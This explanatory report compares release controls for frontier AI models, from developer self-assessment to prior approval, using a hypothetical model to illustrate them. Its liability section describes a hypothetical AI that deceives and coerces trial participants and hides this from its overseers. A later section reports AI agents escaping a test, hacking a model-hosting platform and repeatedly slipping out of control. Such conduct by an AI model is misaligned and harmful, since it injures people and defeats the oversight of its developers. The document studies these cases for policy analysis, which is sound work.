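# Who should decide whether an AI model may be released: the developer, an independent auditor or a regulator

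## What release means and the kinds of control over it

The company that develops an AI model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release to the public. Legislators, developers and researchers disagree over whether to leave that decision with the company, give it to an independent auditor, or require a regulator's permission. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

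A frontier model takes months to make. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. This sets the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how it responds and amounts to a single computer file. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until the results are satisfactory. Engineers then connect the model to filters, web access and a chat window.

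Some of the tests concern safety. An evaluation may measure what the model can do (such as find unknown flaws in software or coach an amateur through growing a virus), how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards stop users from getting harmful help from a model, and include trained refusals, filters and checks on account holders' identities. The developer's staff often use the model long before outsiders do, a practice called internal deployment.

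### Forms of release

Releasing a model means making it available to people other than its developer. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats release as a scale from fully closed to fully open, and three points on that scale matter most here.

In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a few chosen customers or researchers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives two reasons for starting small: the developer can still update or switch off every copy with little disruption, and a flaw that surfaces early does less damage. A public service opens the model to anyone with an account. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor the model's use, change it, or withdraw it. In an open-weight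 release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can then run or alter the model. This helps researchers and poorer organisations a good deal, but the developer cannot recall the model, and users can strip out its safeguards.

A single model may pass through several of these forms. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between releases. Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Release can therefore happen without a decision, through a leak, or it can involve a series of decisions, in which case a rule has to specify which of them it governs.

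### Six kinds of control

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of getting developers to follow safety standards: voluntary self-regulation, legal mandates that an authority enforces after a breach, and licences. A finer scale has six steps, in roughly rising order of strictness. The steps differ in who sets the standard, who judges whether a model meets it, what happens if nobody acts by the deadline, and who must prove the case.

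| Control | Who sets the standard | Who judges before release | If nobody acts by the deadline | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | The developer, if anyone | The developer | There is no deadline | Whoever complains of harm afterwards |
| Self-declaration | A government or industry body | The developer, which signs a statement | Without a signature, no lawful release | Whoever says the statement is false |
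| Self-assessment against a required standard | The law, often leaving detail to the developer | The developer, which must run tests and keep records | Without a finished assessment, no lawful release | The developer documents its case; the authority proves a breach |
| Independent verification | The government, or a body it accredits | An outside auditor | Release waits only if the law makes the audit a condition | The developer, to the auditor |
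| Government testing without a veto | The agency, for its own tests | The agency advises; the developer decides | The model goes out | The agency, by persuasion |
| Prior approval | The regulator or the legislature | The regulator | The statute decides: silence may mean yes or no | The developer, to the regulator |

The table gives the usual arrangement in each case, but legislators can combine its features differently. A deadline can settle a case without anyone judging the product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models much as the United States approves aircraft, notes that the American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. A manufacturer that heard nothing in that time could start selling. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that carries it then loses.

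To see how the six work in practice, suppose a company called Larkfield finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March. It plans a limited preview for 1 May and a public service for 1 June. In late March its biologists find that Heron, without its filters, can guide a novice through one difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. With the filters on, testers still get the answer in 2 out of 100 attempts. Nobody at Larkfield is sure whether that rate is tolerable.

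**No control.** Only Larkfield's managers can stop Heron. They can do so any day up to 1 June, or later by shutting the service down. If someone is harmed, courts may get involved under ordinary law.

Under **self-declaration**, the law requires a model's safeguards to withstand determined misuse and an executive to sign a statement that they do. The developer cannot release Heron if the executive refuses to sign. If she signs on 30 May, the developer releases it two days later, and an official who doubts the statement can investigate only after the release.

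**Self-assessment against a required standard.** Larkfield must now run a prescribed set of attacks on the filters, compare the result with a limit and keep the records. If the law sets the limit at 1 in 100, Heron fails, and Larkfield must improve the filters before 1 June or break the law. If Larkfield set the limit itself, the outcome may differ. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's frontier law leaves companies to fill in the requirements as they establish best practice. Either way, the people who run the test work for Larkfield. The authority can fine the company for a breach, but it may not learn of the breach until months after release.

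**Independent verification.** An auditor gets access to Heron in April, and its own testers break the filters 6 times in 100. On 20 May it refuses to certify the model. If the law requires a certificate for release, the auditor has stopped Heron, at least until Larkfield repairs the filters. But an audit doesn't have to come before release, or even examine a particular model. Illinois's 2026 law, the first state law in the US to require outside audits, will have auditors check each year whether large developers comply with their own published safety frameworks, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Under an annual audit like this, Heron could be on sale for most of a year before the auditor reported.

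**Government testing without a veto.** A federal agency tests Heron from 1 April to 30 April. It also gets through the filters 6 times in 100, perhaps with methods it will not describe, and tells Larkfield the result. The preview opens on 1 May unless Larkfield decides otherwise. The United States adopted this form on paper in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release to other trusted partners. The examination therefore comes before the preview, not just before the public launch.

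Under **prior approval**, Larkfield applies on 1 April and the regulator has 60 days to decide. If the statute counts a preview as a release, Larkfield cannot go ahead with its plan for 1 May. By 31 May the regulator can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as limiting Heron to verified laboratories. Larkfield has to show that 2 in 100 is safe enough, so the regulator can refuse without showing that it is dangerous. If the regulator has not decided by the end of 31 May, Larkfield can release Heron on 1 June only if the statute treats a missed deadline as approval.

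Approval can also be required before a model is trained. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator authorise the training run based on the developer's security measures and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. A regulator with that power could have stopped Heron from being trained the previous autumn. Anderljung and colleagues suggest considering permission at that stage because a model can be stolen before its release, and a company can put it to consequential use without ever releasing it.

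### Permits, licences and powers to block

Prior approval can apply to a product or to a firm. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each new design, which the Federal Aviation Administration grants after ground and flight tests that it plans with the maker. Drugs are approved in much the same way. A bank, by contrast, is licensed as a firm, and supervisors look at how it conducts its business instead of approving each loan.

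Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish regulating products from regulating companies by how risk arises. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can quickly make a sound product risky. They think AI developers resemble banks and want regulation to apply to large developers instead of particular models, though they leave open how strict it should be.

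If each model needs a permit, Larkfield must get a new one for Heron 2, and someone must decide how much retraining makes Heron a new model. Under a company licence, Larkfield can launch Heron 2 without asking, but if the regulator withdraws the licence, Larkfield can no longer offer any of its products.

A duty to obtain permission also differs from a power to block, because it makes releasing without permission unlawful even if the model is harmless. When an official has only a power to block, release is lawful until the official uses it, so the official has to notice the model, act in time and usually give reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes such a power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Senior officials could halt a release at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court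 would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Heron's 2 in 100 would probably not meet that standard by itself.

From outside, a government power to block releases can be hard to tell apart from a requirement to get permission first. The executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Ten days later, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, the government used export-control law to bar people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress adds that this forced both models out of public access. Later that month, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme a preapproval regime in practice. It also pointed to OpenAI's GPT 5.6, which appeared to be going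 only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Legally, though, these were uses of a power to block and requests that a developer accepted. A company that expects to be blocked may still act as if it needed permission, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also refers to de facto licensing. It is difficult to check how closely the arrangement resembles licensing because the White House has not published the testing framework it completed in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

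### Which models a rule covers

Few people propose to put every AI model through an audit or a permit procedure, so laws use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny above that value than below it.

The most common quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations.

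*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the main reasons for counting operations. Among models of the same type, compute correlates strongly with ability. It is fairly easy to measure, and because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Larkfield also knows before training starts how much compute it has planned for Heron, but it learns about Heron's abilities only during and after training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says legislators chose compute mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous models early, if imperfectly.

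Revenue thresholds apply to companies. The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Larkfield trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations but had only $400 million in revenue, it would be a frontier developer with lighter duties and would not be subject to the Illinois audit. Thresholds can also be based on spending. New York's legislature first passed a version that used $100 million of annual spending on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and Ball and Ramakrishnan offer $1 billion of yearly spending on AI research and development as an illustration. A spending threshold covers a well-funded laboratory that sells little, which a revenue threshold would miss.

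Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's ability than it was when legislators adopted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. It was one of a new type of model that performs better when it has longer to work on each question, which takes extra computing after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to this extra computing.

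It can also be unclear what computing to count, such as whether a failed run that the developer restarts counts twice, or whether the computing that produced artificial training data counts at all. California and New York include later fine-tuning in the total, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But the figures come from the developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of checking them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions some critics who expect companies to stop just short of the threshold.

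A fixed computing threshold also becomes too broad over time, since more ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. The EU can also directly designate a model that falls below the threshold.

The alternative is to define the covered models by what they can do. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This kind of definition tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does. However, because the tests are secret, a developer cannot tell whether its own model is covered and has to ask the government. Ball and Ramakrishnan also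 argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it.

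## The case for free release with liability afterwards

Some people would let Larkfield release Heron on 1 June without anyone's permission, and leave the courts to deal with any harm that follows. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this permissionless innovation. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he writes that the law can default to a red light, under which innovators need permission, or a green light, under which they don't. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the red light the "mother, may I" approach.

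The default of free release has exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, an early application of the idea to AI by Thierer, Castillo and Russell, allows restrictions if someone makes a compelling case for them. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer's test is whether there is a concrete, near-term threat. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on the critic instead of the developer.

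The argument became urgent for its supporters in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much like a medicine. Two think-tank analysts opposed the idea that month: Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, for the Center for Data Innovation, and Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

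### The premises and the objections to them

Supporters of free release think that most harm comes from what particular people do with a model and that the law already forbids most of it. Fraud, for example, is illegal even if a chatbot wrote the letter. Castro compares models to software, publishing and speech, for which American law imposes liability after publication rather than requiring approval beforehand. He similarly argues that software was already insecure before frontier models made it easier to exploit, so the remedy is to fix the software. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks of any proposal where the risk arises and whether the remedy targets that point.

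But laws against misuse work poorly when the culprit is anonymous, abroad or penniless, and a model like Heron might let such a person do harm that once took trained specialists. Supervising one developer is also easier than supervising millions of users. Castro replies that a permit would not keep the ability from determined wrongdoers, because they could download open-weight models released in other countries. He wants Congress to instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models and develop targeted safeguards. His reply is strong if foreign open models are as capable as the American model that needs the permit. If they are some months behind, a permit could still provide those months for repairing vulnerable software.

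A second premise is that people learn what a model is good and bad for mainly by using it. Lyons distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the probability of a known failure, from uncertainty, where one can't list the possible failures. Trials can measure a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons doubts that a government programme could certify a language model as safe, and thinks a certificate would give false reassurance. Benefits are also hard to foresee. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that no lawmaker or regulator of 30 years ago expected the internet to produce so many small online businesses.

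Uncertainty can equally be a reason to hold a model back. Learning by use does little harm when the mistakes are small and the developer can correct them, but nobody can correct every copy of an open-weight model. In reply, Lyons points out that Anthropic found the danger of Mythos in its own tests and, without a government order, limited the preview to companies that could use it to strengthen their defences. This is good evidence that a developer can act responsibly, but it is hard to reconcile with his point about uncertainty. If Anthropic's tests could reveal before release that Mythos was dangerous, an outside examiner's tests might have done so too. Lyons can still make the narrower claim that no test can show a model to be safe.

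Supporters also doubt that anyone can write a sound safety standard for such a new technology. Lyons expects licensing to push companies towards similar products and to favour established firms that can afford to comply. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons would have courts establish through lawsuits, case by case, which abilities and design choices cause injury, and let industry practitioners build standards from the results.

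Courts need standards too, however. A jury in a negligence case has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and it will struggle if the experts don't know. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a jury has one advantage over a regulator. It decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, which gives some evidence of how risky the system was, but by then somebody has already been hurt.

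The last premise is that officials have reason to refuse too often. The public will blame an official who approves a model that later helps someone to kill, but if she delays a useful model for a year, most of the people it would have helped never find out. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* cites the caution of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and predicts that an AI regulator would block life-saving services on a hunch that they might later give harmful information. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model might speed up work across the entire economy. Castro cites safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years, whereas the development of an AI model is often measured in months.

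Officials may also have political motives. Castro thinks Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies that are out of political favour.

A developer's incentives are skewed in the opposite direction, because the developer earns money from an early release while strangers bear much of the harm if the release goes badly. Lyons replies that reputation and commercial interest restrain developers, and that litigation restrains them further by holding them responsible for harm. The strength of this reply depends on how much a developer expects to pay for harm, and supporters of liability disagree about whether current law makes developers pay enough.

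### Three versions of the view

The most permissive version of this approach adds no new rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock attribute it to Thierer and other libertarian writers, who would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging self-regulation through "soft law", such as voluntary guidance. Castro's position is close to this, since the tests he wants CAISI to run would leave the release decision with the developer.

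Lyons gives a larger role to the courts, whose main tools are negligence and product liability. To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks this standard is too lenient on AI companies. If a driver hits someone with a large car, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether Larkfield ran the usual tests on Heron and installed the usual filters. If Larkfield did both, a victim might lose even though the company knew that attackers got past the filters in 2 of 100 attempts.

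Strict product liability is more favourable to victims because they have to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. It applies only if the court regards the model as a product. George Mason University (2026) slides on chatbot liability describe how much depends on this classification, which would bring in a well-developed body of law on defective design and missing warnings. To the extent that it holds, Castro's comparison of models to publishing and speech weakens the case for a permit, but it also weakens the case for treating a model as a defective product afterwards.

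Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants much stronger liability to replace most regulation. He agrees with Lyons that regulators can't write adequate rules, but he doesn't trust existing law to restrain developers. He would make them strictly liable for harm from frontier AI, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Such people pay for the harm that the dangerous activity causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. Larkfield would then have to ask whether releasing Heron was worth the risk at all, and would have a reason to invent better safeguards instead of copying the usual ones. Weil expects this to slow a release only when the likely damages approach the benefits, which is when he thinks a release should be slowed.

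### Putting a price on near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes, because a company that causes a trillion-dollar catastrophe will go bankrupt long before it has paid. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts charge the company for that risk through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation. Weil describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

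In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. This is divided among the hundred participants as punitive damages, so each receives another $20 million, 200 times their compensation.

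An award of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every deployment this dangerous ends in a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, developers would pay an average of $200 million per deployment, so the award would have to be $20 billion. More generally, if there are *n* punished near misses for every catastrophe of cost *H*, the developer must pay *H*/*n* for each near miss. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most *M*, the scheme can fully price only catastrophes that cost up to *n* × *M*.

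How large a catastrophe the scheme can cover therefore depends on how common near misses are. Weil considers one case with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe and another with only 10. If a developer and its insurers could pay $10 billion, the scheme would cover catastrophes of up to $10 trillion in the first case but only $100 billion in the second, a tenth of the loss in the clinical-trial example. Weil accepts that governments may need FDA-style approval as a backstop if near misses turn out to be rare, but he sees no strong reason to expect that they will.

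A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this danger. He would heavily weight the damages formula so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This would be hard for a jury to assess, since it must already estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier and with less evidence.

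American law would have to change first. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to make the award a large multiple of the compensation. State courts could relax these rules, but Weil prefers legislation because developers need to know the rules before they decide what to release.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. In practice, it would often let an insurer stop a release, so his version is more restrictive than permissionless innovation.

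### What courts are deciding now

Many current lawsuits concern conversations with chatbots. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a case in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep suicidal users engaged. The plaintiffs' firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits in April 2026 for families affected by the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict product liability and negligence, so the plaintiff will still have a claim if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

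Two other lawsuits test whether a developer is liable for what its AI agents do on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents ran on experimental models, so a rule about public release might not have applied, but liability doesn't depend on release. It usually requires a victim who is willing to sue, though, and Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The same article quotes Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil claims of this kind to rest on negligence.

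Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent because of the breach. LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, which prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove the rest of its claim. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them. The court may have to decide what a company knows when no employee intended the break-in. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

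California sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is true, it weakens Lyons's hope that litigation will reveal which designs are dangerous, since a court can learn only from incidents it knows about.

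The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, though counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled would make it far larger. An injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. California and LASST both want the court to control OpenAI's future conduct, and neither is asking for damages. If they win, a judge will set rules for one developer to prevent further harm, after an accident has shown the need for them.

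## The case for self-assessment by developers

When the law requires self-assessment, the developer must look for dangers before release, whereas an injunction against a developer after an accident comes too late for the people already hurt. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all base their rules for frontier models on self-assessment.

The main argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows the model best. Larkfield's staff know what data went into Heron, can run it with the filters removed, and can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Outsiders have this access only if Larkfield grants it. Larkfield's biologists found the virus problem in late March, before an auditor would have had access, and their colleagues could start repairing the filters the same day.

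A developer can also change its tests as fast as its models change. Larkfield, for example, can replace a test as soon as Heron gets every question right. A legislature can't move that fast. New York's legislature passed the first version of its frontier law in June 2025, and the final version takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A test written into the first version would have been a year and a half old before any company had to run it.

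Publication is supposed to keep the developer honest. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some gave too little information to protect the public. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, therefore made publication compulsory. Once Larkfield has published its limits, researchers and employees can compare them with what it does, and the state can sue if the two differ. This part of the case doesn't depend on trusting Larkfield, but it works only if Larkfield stands to lose more by breaking a promise than by delaying Heron, which depends on the details of each law.

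### What the EU requires before release

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

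Signing the Code is voluntary, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the AI Act. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Suppose that Larkfield has signed the Code and plans to train Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU threshold. Before it can offer Heron to European customers on 1 May, it must do the following:

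1. Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will exceed 10^25 operations. If Larkfield settles its plans on 1 October, it has until 15 October.
2. Confirm a safety framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 12 November if it notified on the last day, and in any case at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must get an unredacted copy within five business days.
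3. Run lighter tests during development, at points that the framework fixes in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.
4. Carry out a full risk assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable.
5. Write a Model Report that explains the decision, and give the AI Office access to it.

The full assessment begins with a list of risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, Larkfield works out scenarios, tests Heron, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a range of probabilities or a single word such as "moderate".

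Larkfield then compares the results with criteria it wrote itself. For the compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of ability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. Larkfield must explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. If its limit for successful attacks on the filters is 1 in 100 attempts, Heron fails with a rate of 2 in 100, and Larkfield must improve the filters or restrict access, then repeat the assessment. If the limit is 5 in 100 and the safety margin lowers it to 3, Heron passes.

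The Code also calls for outside evaluators before release, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, along with Larkfield's reasons for proceeding, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but Larkfield doesn't have to wait for the Office to read the report or reply before releasing the model.

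CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. However, it makes less information public than the argument for self-assessment would suggest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks. The AI Office is therefore the main reader of Larkfield's full reasoning.

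### What the AI Office can do afterwards

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first choice and keeps these powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

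Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

After release, the provider must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code also requires it to give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These evaluators may therefore find something the provider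 left out of its Model Report.

The AI Office needs enough skilled people to read the reports and repeat some of the tests. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups said they wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* mentions a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Self-assessment needs fewer officials than licensing, but it is little more than a signed statement if nobody checks the assessments.

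### Internal control and notified bodies

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or running a power grid. Being a powerful general-purpose model does not by itself make Heron high-risk, but a tool that used Heron to rank job applicants would count as high-risk.

For most of these purposes, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE mark that European products carry. The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. If the provider has fully applied official European standards, it may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has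 designated to certify products. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use the notified body and can't sell the system without a certificate. AI that is part of a medical device or a lift goes through the procedure for that product, which often also involves a notified body.

The EU AI Act's rule for biometrics is awkward for supporters of self-assessment, because it requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, when there is no agreed standard for the provider to apply. Frontier models have no official standards yet either, which is partly why the Act relies on a code of practice for them, but it still leaves their assessment to the provider. A supporter could answer that a notified body would also have no standard to apply, and would know less about the model.

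These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The postponement doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

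California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors. Even if Larkfield counts as a large developer, it can choose its own limit for Heron.

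The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. Deployment includes giving the model to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Larkfield's report would therefore be due by the preview on 1 May, not the public launch on 1 June.

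The law also covers models in internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, though. A model's escape from control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not meet any of these conditions.

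The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

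The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and in shortening the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, without new legislation.

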